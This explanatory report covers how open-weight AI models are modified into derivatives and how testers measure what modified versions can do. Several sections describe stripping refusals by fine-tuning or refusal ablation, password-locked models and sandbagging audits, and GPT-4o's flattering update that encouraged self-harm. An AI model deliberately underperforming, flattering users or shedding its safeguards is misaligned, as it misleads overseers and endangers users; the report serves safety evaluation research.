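# Removing and Recovering Dangerous Capabilities in Fine-Tuned Versions of Public AI Models

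## How is a specialised model made from a public one?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose learned parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Companies such as Alibaba, Google, Meta and OpenAI publish such models, and other people adapt them. For example, a hospital might train one on clinical notes, or a hobbyist might teach one to draw in a particular style. A derivative is a model that someone makes by further training, editing, merging or compressing another model's weights. The model it started from is its base model, or parent. A popular release can have thousands of derivatives.

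Developers would rather not spread some abilities at all, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. If a base model has such an ability, its derivatives may have it too. If the developer suppressed the ability before release, someone who modifies the model or one of its derivatives may restore it. The likelihood of either outcome depends a good deal on how each kind of modification changes the weights.

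### Weights, pretraining and post-training

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that might come next. Along the way, the calculation multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, most of which are arranged in large tables called matrices. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has about 27 billion weights. Publishing a model means publishing the files that contain its weights, along with a description of how they fit together.

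Training sets a model's weights, beginning with pretraining. The developer starts from random weights and has the model predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more probable. Models learn most of their core knowledge at this stage, according to research surveyed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The pretrained model can continue a text but is an unreliable assistant. In post-training, the developer turns it into a useful one by training it on sample conversations, scored tasks, and examples of declining harmful requests.

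(Researchers also say "base model" for a model that has had pretraining only. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, the term means whatever the derivative started from, post-trained or not.)

### What each method changes

**Full fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, with every weight free to move. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, write it as an operation that takes the existing parameters θ as its starting point and minimises

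−Σ log p(y | x)

over the pairs (x, y) in the new dataset, where x is a prompt and y the desired answer. In words: make the desired answers more probable. The sum contains nothing about skills outside the dataset, so whatever else the parent could do tends to survive, unless the updates happen to disturb it.

Moving every weight takes a lot of memory. **Low-rank adaptation**, or LoRA, is the usual economy. Take a single matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. The developer freezes W and trains two thin matrices instead: B, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the developer can add it on:

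W' = W + BA

B and A together hold 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 trained parameters, or one for every 256 in the original matrix. The 8 is the rank, which means the update can alter the matrix's behaviour along at most eight independent directions, even though it may change all 16.8 million entries. Eight directions are enough for many purposes. The developer can then publish B and A alone as a small "adapter" file, which is useless without the base model, or add BA to W and publish a full-sized model. Ogawa and colleagues treat LoRA and full fine-tuning as the same relation because each turns one set of parameters into another.

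**Continued pretraining** keeps training the model to predict raw text, but on new material, such as the literature of a scientific field or text in a language that the original data covered poorly. Developers tend to use it to add a lot of new knowledge.

**Reinforcement learning** needs no example answers. A program or another model scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. It suits work that is easier to check than to demonstrate, such as writing code that has to pass a test. The Chinese company Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class, largely this way. Its announcement on the Kimi blog describes joint reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains". Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on the company's internal test of long coding jobs, up from 55.95% for the earlier Kimi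 K3.

**Distillation** is training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, so the teacher can be a closed model whose weights have never been released. This makes it less clear which model is the student's parent. For example, the distilled versions of R1 that the Chinese lab DeepSeek published in January 2025 started from Qwen and Llama weights but got their reasoning style from R1.

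**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models of the same shape, number by number, without any training. The simplest method is to average them. **Quantisation** stores each weight with fewer bits. A 27-billion-parameter model fills about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 13.5 at 4 bits, which a good home computer can hold. The rounding introduces small errors, but the aim is for the model to do the same things using less memory.

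For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had annotators classify 2,875 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which make up about half of all downloads there. Quantised models accounted for 12.2% of these downloads in 2025, up from 1.1% in 2023. Models made with LoRA and similar parameter-saving methods accounted for 8.8% in 2025, and merged models for 1.3%, down from 3.8% in 2023.

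Hugging Face's own labels are coarser, sorting the links between models into fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantisations. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the "finetune" label covers full fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The label therefore does not show whether a derivative's maker adjusted its tone with a few hundred examples or put it through a very large amount of reinforcement learning.

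### Model trees

A model tree has an arrow from each parent model to each of its children. As Ogawa and colleagues define it, the root is a pretrained model and every other model has exactly one parent.

Here is a small one, partly invented. At the root is Kimi K3, from July 2026. An arrow leads from it to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", and from whose training it removed material on cyberattacks. Now suppose that a software firm fine-tunes K3.1 Pro on Japanese contract law, and that a volunteer publishes a 4-bit quantisation of the firm's model. That makes a line of four models. If somebody else quantises K3 directly, the tree gains a second branch, and the new model is a sibling of K3.1 Pro. A lawyer who downloads the compressed contract model depends on decisions by Moonshot, the firm and the volunteer, and may have heard only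 of the volunteer. (Even the real part of this tree is a little blurry. Moonshot's phrase leaves open whether the extra training began from the finished K3 or from the pretrained model underneath it.)

Actual trees can have more branches. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, including the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Its tree held 147 models over five generations. IBM's original had eighteen children, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantisations. Only two of the fine-tunes and none of the quantisations had children of their own, so nearly all of the family descends through those two fine-tunes rather than directly from IBM's original.

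A merged model has more than one parent, so a family that includes merges is not strictly a tree. The record of parentage also depends on developers being honest and diligent. Naming a parent on Hugging Face is optional, and Ogawa and colleagues note that the site has no mechanism for checking what developers declare, although researchers have built tests that infer an undeclared parent. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of models had no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model's uses and risks, and that the cards tended to get shorter from parent to child.

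### Capability and willingness

A model's capability, meaning what it can do when it tries, is different from its willingness, meaning what it will agree to do. When a chatbot declines to explain how to pick a lock, we learn something about its willingness but almost nothing about whether it knows how.

Refusal training changes a model's willingness to answer harmful requests. The developer collects such requests, pairs each one with a polite refusal, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. In the formula above, x is the request, y is the refusal, and training makes y more probable. Nothing in the formula rewards removing the model's knowledge of how locks work. That knowledge also helps the model answer many harmless questions, so erasing it would make those answers worse. It is easier for training to make the model recognise a type of request and start its reply with a refusal, which leaves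 the weights that produce the answer largely unchanged from pretraining.

The behaviour of modified models supports this argument about what training has reason to do. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe as released. In some of them, the fine-tuning data was entirely benign. Such data can hardly have taught the models anything dangerous, so any dangerous ability that appeared afterwards must already have been in the weights. They also report that thousands of text models now in circulation were fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. A model that has lost its refusals may agree to a task and then get it wrong, but these findings do mean that testing a model as released, refusals included, can badly understate what a fine-tuned version could do.

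Many commercial AI services also use filters that scan requests and replies for dangerous content. These filters are separate programs that don't change the model's weights, so anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave them out.

### Why nobody can take a model back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model that then powered ChatGPT. People outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when they wrote. If that model had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have deleted its own copy and published a better one, but it could not have changed or deleted the copies on other people's machines. Derivatives make this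 problem worse because every full-sized one contains a modified copy of the parent's weights, under another name and often on another account.

Monitoring fails for much the same reason. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and cut people off. The developer can't do this with an open-weight model, which users can run wherever they like. Download counts are also a poor guide to where a model has gone. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of who uses which open models, points out that a large deployment can show up as one download if the operator copies the weights once and serves them from its own machines. A count from one site also misses downloads from others, such as ModelScope.

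### How many derivatives there are, and what they are for

Hugging Face had more than three million public models at the end of November 2026, more than 170,000 of them built on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a summary of the company's autumn survey by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In August, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives and put their growth at 180 to 210 a day, as quoted by Constellation Research. Four months at that pace would bring the total to roughly 175,000, which is consistent with the November figure.

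Other counts are much higher because they measure something different. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if every model tagged Qwen is included. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were over 300,000. Hugging Face's narrower count is probably the one to use, because it comes with a trend and Alibaba has an obvious interest in a large number.

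A total for all families is harder to find. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot with 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models. But the snapshot contains only 1.86 million models, so the number of links cannot be the number of derivatives.

The sources agree better on which model families people build from. Google's models came second in the August count with 82,506 derivatives. The ratios in the same passage imply about 58,000 for Meta, including about 32,000 from its Llama series. Qwen's lead is larger still among new derivatives. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 prominent language models and counted the derivatives that named one of them as parent, leaving out those with five downloads or fewer and those that only repackage a model for local use. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose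 from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, by which time Llama's had fallen to 11% from a peak of 44% in August 2024. A very large number of derivatives could therefore inherit any fault or dangerous skill in a major Qwen release.

Most models on the site see little use. A Chinese account of the August survey, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, reports that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. One can ignore the rarely downloaded models for most purposes, but not entirely when considering misuse, since a capable user needs only one download.

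The purpose of derivatives is the least well-measured thing about them, because the metadata records the form of a task but little about its use. The most common label in the data of Laufer and colleagues, text generation, would fit a medical assistant and a role-playing character equally well. They found that derivatives drift from supporting many languages towards English only, and that the model with the most direct derivatives was an image generator, FLUX.1-dev. Longpre and colleagues report that much of the activity around image models consists of adapters for particular artistic styles. They also describe intermediaries who mostly repackage other people's models to run on ordinary hardware. Three such groups had over 22% of recent downloads. Hugging Face mentions search, tagging and document processing as typical jobs for the smallest models, and coding and reasoning for those with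 a few billion parameters. The number of scientific models is growing quickly. 凤凰网 reports 14,800 new ones between January and 20 November 2026, against about 6,200 in the same period of 2025, though that count does not separate derivatives from models trained from scratch.

A small part of modified public models are made to do harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that researchers have found text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

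## Does further training add new abilities or bring out old ones?

When a fine-tuned model passes a chemistry exam that its base model failed, the training may have taught it new chemistry, or it may only have brought out ability the base model already had. Which of these is more common matters to anyone judging a release. A thorough test of the base model covers much of what its thousands of derivatives could do if fine-tuning mostly redirects existing abilities, but a lot less if fine-tuning often adds new ones.

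Most of the evidence suggests that light fine-tuning redirects existing abilities rather than adding new ones. Whether long reinforcement learning adds new abilities is still an open question, but some recent experiments suggest that it can combine a base model's skills into procedures that the base model almost never produces on its own.

### The wrapper account

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied tiny models whose abilities they had chosen. They generated strings of letters from an artificial grammar and trained a small model on several tasks, such as counting how often a given letter appears in a string. In the most telling version, the model practised almost entirely on the letter a before they fine-tuned it to count b's.

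They also designed some of the fine-tuning sets so that every string contained exactly one more b than a. On these sets, a model could get every answer right without counting the b's, by counting the a's, which it already knew how to do, and adding one.

After this fine-tuning the model did badly when asked to count a's, as if the old skill had gone. Jain and colleagues looked for it in several ways:

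- **Pruning.** They deleted the neurons that most interfered with counting a's. When the fine-tuning had used small updates, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to bring much of the old skill back, and the model got worse at its new task.
- **Probing.** A linear probe is a simple formula, a weighted sum, that researchers fit to a model's internal activity to see whether it contains some piece of information. In most variants, a probe could still read off the number of a's.
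- **Reverse fine-tuning.** They trained the model to count a's again. If it had practised both letters a good deal before fine-tuning, it recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the trap case it took about 3,000, against 4,500 for a comparison model that had started out counting b's.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning left the original counter in place and added a small adjustment on top, which they call a wrapper. In another set-up, they wrote a program for counting a's directly into a model's weights so that they could see which letters affected its answer. After gentle fine-tuning to count b's, the model's answer still depended on the a's.

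They then tested something closer to ordinary language by training small models to write children's stories with features such as plot twists, and fine-tuning them in several ways to leave the twists out. Some of these models still wrote twists quite often, so the fairest comparison is between the two that used them in only 12% of stories and a control model that had the same rate but had never seen twist stories in pretraining. After 300 steps of training on twists, the two models used them in 69% and 81% of stories, and the control in 44%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up.

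These are toy models, and the wrapper account doesn't hold even for all of them. When the one-more-b shortcut failed on some of the training strings and the updates were large enough, the model did learn to count b's properly. A reasonable reading is that training makes the easiest change that works. That is often an adjustment to an existing skill, but if no adjustment works and training goes on long enough, the model may have to learn a new skill.

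### Measuring a model's reach with pass@k

Reinforcement learning seems the method most likely to add abilities the base model lacks, because the model tries different approaches and training strengthens those that succeed. Game-playing programs have discovered strategies this way that no human taught them. To find out whether language models do the same, researchers have to distinguish problems the base model can't solve from those it solves only rarely.

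The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. In an invented example, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on each attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
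| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

Training has made the model far more reliable and has also reduced the number of problems it can solve at all.

In practice, researchers draw n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

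Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found similar crossing curves. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, using a program to check the final answers. On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On held-out problems from the same collection, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 questions, the base model solved 23 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

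The pattern held for code and for questions about images, and it varied little across six reinforcement learning algorithms. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning of this kind makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. In contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (trained on R1's outputs) beat its base model at every k, presumably because it learned new solutions from the stronger model.

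This result is to be expected because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. If all attempts at a problem fail, they all score the same, and training has nothing to strengthen. On problems the model sometimes solves, training favors the approaches that succeed most often and may suppress rarer ones that other problems need.

### The replies

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) objects that pass@k rewards luck, because a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning and gets more chances to do so as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand attempts leave plenty of room for luck. The paper proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained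 with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every k tested, up to 1,024.

They also gave an argument for why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and p the share of attempts that are sound. Training compares each attempt with the average of its group. For a large group, a sound attempt has an expected score of

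(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the spread of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β, so sound reasoning becomes more common.

The objection is fair, but it probably does not overturn the original finding. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, and 24 of the 25 had at least one sound solution. They also saw the same crossing in code, where passing a full set of tests by guesswork is nearly impossible. Wen and colleagues relied on an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning, though they checked its reliability by hand. Their formula also applies only if the model makes some sound attempts before training. It explains how training makes good reasoning more frequent, which is compatible with redirection.

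*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) offers a better case for new abilities. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on invented rules for rewriting strings, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule might shrink *ae* to *c* and another *bc* to *a*. In reinforcement learning, the model received a long string and earned a reward only if it reduced the string to the right letter. It could write at most 256 tokens, and on the harder problems the usual method of applying one rule at a time would have exceeded that limit. To solve those problems, the model had to merge steps, for example by turning *bae* straight into *a*.

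Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. The researchers checked each step against the rules and found that the model increasingly used valid merged steps rather than invalid ones. For comparison, they used a simpler method, fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts. That model improved faster at first but then stalled, having learned many invalid shortcuts that happened to appear in successful solutions.

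They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, after teaching it the individual steps. The starting model rarely solved circuits that needed merged steps. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four rising levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per circuit. It also correctly applied one kind of merged step that training had never required, on 7 of the 9 circuits where it could be used.

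The model could already perform the individual steps, and the difficulty came from the limit on length, so with more room it might have reached many of the answers anyway. Further training gave it a set of efficient procedures. Abdulsalam and colleagues describe this similarly: "The base model provides the ingredients; RL builds the procedures." The result also depended on how the steps were ordered in pretraining. When they changed pretraining so that the shrinking steps were just as common but less often followed one another, the model's use of the merged steps did not grow in the same way.

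Other experiments disagree about how far this goes:

- Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small Qwen model to solve disguised arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, models that knew one method levelled off at about 50% to 60%. Models that knew both reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which method suited which puzzle. None invented a new method.
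- *OMEGA* (2025) found that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both, and scored near zero in most settings that called for a new strategy.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, got a more encouraging result on a game of combining numbers to hit a target. Their models reused partial solutions in arrangements that they had not met in training.
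- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reported gains at both pass@1 and pass@256 across Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method adds guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the base model's limit, so it borrows from outside in the way that distillation does.

The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps, while in the string-rewriting experiment, merged steps began to spread only after about 5,000 training steps. Training steps in the two experiments aren't strictly comparable, but Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect of training length within a single experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*. Short training mostly taught a small Qwen model to present its answers in the required format. A further 2,000 steps raised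 the share of correct answers, regardless of format, from 30% to 41%.

Even so, most of Du and colleagues' findings favour redirection. They took 29 grade-school maths problems that another small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. The problems were fairly easy, and the original model's average success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%, so the result is weak evidence about hard problems.

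In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to find which tokens accounted for the improvement from reinforcement learning. Training had raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain. With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which again suggests that training had reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

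The 4% figure may understate the effect of the substituted tokens. Each one affects everything the base model writes after it, and the hybrid's solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's. A large part of being good at maths may be knowing what to write at the few points where a solution can go wrong.

Wen and colleagues note that most studies of the subject have used models of up to 32 billion parameters, and many of the experiments concern only mathematics. Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly a hundred times that size, and its reinforcement learning covered far more than mathematics. Findings from a few hundred training steps on maths problems may therefore not carry over to the largest models.

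Reliability may matter more than whether an ability counts as new when assessing the risk of misuse. Someone who can check answers quickly, for example by running code, can ask a model 256 times and keep an answer that works. People following laboratory instructions usually can't do this, so a model that is right once in 256 attempts is of little use to them. A model that is right nearly half the time is much more useful, even if it can't do anything the first model couldn't.

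### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

If refusal training is itself a thin wrapper over intact abilities, fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose might accidentally damage that wrapper. Jain and colleagues warned of this in 2023. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since seen it in several families of open-weight models.

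Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at various points in training. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Mistral model using two popular collections of everyday questions and answers, with anything related to safety removed. They then gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled. Fine-tuning on either collection raised this share substantially for both models.

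The size of the increase depended partly on chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests after one run and 82% after another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this gap came from randomness in how the models generate replies, since the same checkpoint scored differently from one test to the next. A developer who fine-tunes and tests only once could easily mistake a chance low score for evidence that a training method is safer.

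To find the cause of the damage, they trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same everyday questions. This did much less harm, so the main cause seems to be the new content or style of the training data rather than the act of training. What happens inside the model is less clear. One explanation is that refusals depend on a small set of directions in the weights, which ordinary training overwrites. Seth and colleagues point out that other researchers dispute this because they found that changes affecting safety can't be cleanly separated from those affecting capability.

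Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, through OpenAI's own service, and it became less likely to fulfil unsafe requests. They suspect that OpenAI added its own safeguards during or after the training. People who fine-tune downloaded weights don't get such safeguards automatically.

Researchers had made these models for the purpose. In November 2026, *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reported on fine-tunes that other people had published on Hugging Face. It tested derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 15 public benchmarks and compared them with the original developers' chat versions. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the table gives the average loss in points, so a negative number is an improvement.

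| What the benchmarks measure | Llama family (8 models) | Qwen family (4 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Declining harmful requests | 4.9 | −0.7 |
| Declining to help with cyberattacks | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests that sound alarming | −2.6 | 20.1 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 | 9.2 |

On average, the Llama derivatives became somewhat more likely to help with harmful requests. The Qwen derivatives did not, but they refused many more harmless ones. Individual models varied widely. One Qwen derivative made for coding lost 13 points on harmful requests, while another, made for calling software tools, gained 18 and refused harmless requests much more often.

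The Llama average includes the pretrained version of the model, which has never had refusal training and showed the largest loss. Without it, the average loss on harmful requests falls from 4.9 points to about 3.1. Han and Takahashi also did not choose models at random from Hugging Face. They favoured models with informative documentation and deliberately included some whose makers had set out to make them unsafe. Their results still show that the damage is uneven and that a derivative's stated purpose is a poor guide to it.

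Both studies measure willingness more than capability. Fraser and colleagues describe a request for insults that one model "fulfilled" with a harmless remark about the economy, and they ask whether code for a cyberattack counts as a real harm if it doesn't work. The derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested were, on average, about nine points worse than the originals at general knowledge and reasoning, so the derivatives that agreed to more harmful requests were not necessarily better at carrying them out. Higher refusal scores can also mislead. Seth and colleagues note that such a score is not enough by itself to tell sensible caution from indiscriminate refusal. Measuring how much harm a modified model could help with requires deliberate worst-case training and tests of the skill itself.

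Fine-tuning can increase a model's dangerous capabilities even when the training data contains nothing dangerous. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open-weight model on harmless material from an adjacent field closed about 40% of its gap with a stronger model on a harmful task.

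## How do testers find the most a modified version could do?

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on its own set of long-form questions about making biological weapons. Human experts score roughly 20% on these questions. The original model scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and the copy beat the experts. The original model's score alone would have greatly understated what people could do with the weights.

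Elicitation means using prompts, tools or training to bring out the most a model can do on a task. The elicitation gap is how much difference that makes:

elicitation gap = best score found with effort − score on a plain test

In the example, the gap was more than 20 points. The true gap may be larger, because someone may later find a method that gets a higher score. Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it, but failing to do so never quite proves that the ability is absent.

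Many published scores come from simple tests. For the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, researchers gave 27 models harmful requests one at a time, with no follow-up and no second try after a refusal. They describe every figure as a lower bound.

If a tester gives a model too much help, the score no longer measures the model's own ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where "reasonable" means that the prompt doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. The paper notes that this definition leaves out capabilities that only easy fine-tuning would bring out. The definition therefore suits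 a model that people can only chat with, but it is too narrow for one that they can download and retrain.

### From better prompts to further training

The easiest thing to try is a different prompt. Wording can affect answers in unexpected ways. Greenblatt and colleagues mention earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. A tester can also let the model reason for longer, try known ways around refusals, or ask the same question many times. Asking many times helps most when a program can pick out the right answer (the pass@k measure from the previous section). When nothing can check the answers, a tester can have several copies of the model vote. Wallace and colleagues tried this on one of their biology tests, but it didn't improve the results.

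The next method is to include worked examples in the prompt. A few solved problems show the model what format and standard the tester wants, but somebody has to be able to solve them.

Giving a model tools takes more work, because someone has to build and debug the set-up. The model might get a web browser, a terminal for running commands, or a surrounding program (a "scaffold") that splits up a long task and keeps notes. The score then measures the model and its tools together. That is the right thing to measure when judging misuse, since a misuser has a browser too, but the tester has to stop the model from looking up the answers. OpenAI, for example, blocked the sites that carried solutions to its hacking exercises.

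After that, the tester starts changing the weights. Testers usually remove refusals by fine-tuning the model to comply, but they can also use refusal ablation, which edits the weights to cancel an internal signal associated with refusing. Refusal ablation needs no training, so it can take less work than building a good set of tools, and the order given here is only rough. OpenAI got gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0% without lowering its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

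The most expensive step is training the model in the dangerous domain. This takes suitable data, subject experts, a lot of computing power, and test questions kept out of the training data. It also makes it harder to tell whether the tester found an ability or added one. That distinction hardly matters for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can add the ability too. It matters more that the tester's budget and skill at least match those of the people who might misuse the model.

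### Testing the testers with password-locked models

Testers normally can't check whether elicitation has worked. If a model still does badly after a week of effort, it may be incapable, or the tester may have missed something. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models with a hidden skill of known level.

Researchers fine-tuned a capable model to give a strong model's answer when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model's answer when it did not. The finished model writes good code with the password and bad code without it. The researchers compare a model that hides its abilities to Volkswagen's cars, which hid their high emissions. They then tried to recover the skill without the password, using the model's score with the password as the measure of how much skill there was to recover.

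They did this for coding, mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions, and explaining what is wrong with code. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill, and 512 were not much better than 4. The multiple-choice exam needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from and is easy to memorise.

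Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked the model's abilities in others too, even when the researchers had given each subject its own password. On the multiple-choice exam, however, this varied by subject. This spread helps testers of dangerous skills, who may have good demonstrations for only a small and harmless part of the domain.

Training on demonstrations worked less well when the demonstrations were poor or the task was explaining faults in code. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than it but often fell far short of what they could do with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a 2024 test in which Anthropic trained Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. On the code task, training on the reference explanations never brought the model up to the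 score it got with the password, probably because it could not imitate their style well. Demonstrations in the strong model's own style brought it up to that score, but a real tester wouldn't have those.

Once models are better than people at a skill, there may be no one who can demonstrate it. For that case, the researchers tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to mark answers right or wrong. It recovered most of the skill in coding and in explaining faults, provided that the locked model's visible answers were already right often enough. It did much worse in mathematics, where the weak model was so bad that the locked model, imitating it, rarely gave a correct solution. When the locked model gave random text, reinforcement learning failed because, as in the previous section, training can't reward an answer that the model never gives.

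Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models that had the lock from the start, to test whether fine-tuning removes a lock only because fine-tuning added it. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small.

I would not rely too heavily on these results as a guide to abilities that nobody planted. The researchers first trained the strong model to be good at each task, which may have made the skill unusually easy to recover. The lock is also a very simple rule, and a real model might fail to show an ability for more complicated reasons.

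Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues studied the same problem in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Casper and colleagues cite it, together with the password experiments, as evidence that fine-tuning and other modifications can bring out capabilities that a model doesn't show as released. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a "circuit-broken" model, which starts as a password-locked model and then gets extra training so that both its internal activity and its output change when the password is missing. This extra training is assumed to make the skill harder to elicit.

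Training-based elicitation did well again in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which a team of testers looked for models that were underperforming on purpose. The researchers caution that they had only ten models and one team, and that hidden abilities may be easier to recover from password-locked models than from a model that hides them because of goals it has developed itself.

### What changing the weights reveals that prompts miss

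Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared prompts with weight changes in a more realistic setting, using models from which someone has tried to remove knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge or skill, in this case biology that could help with weapons. They saved each model at eight points during unlearning and added one public model, for a total of 65.

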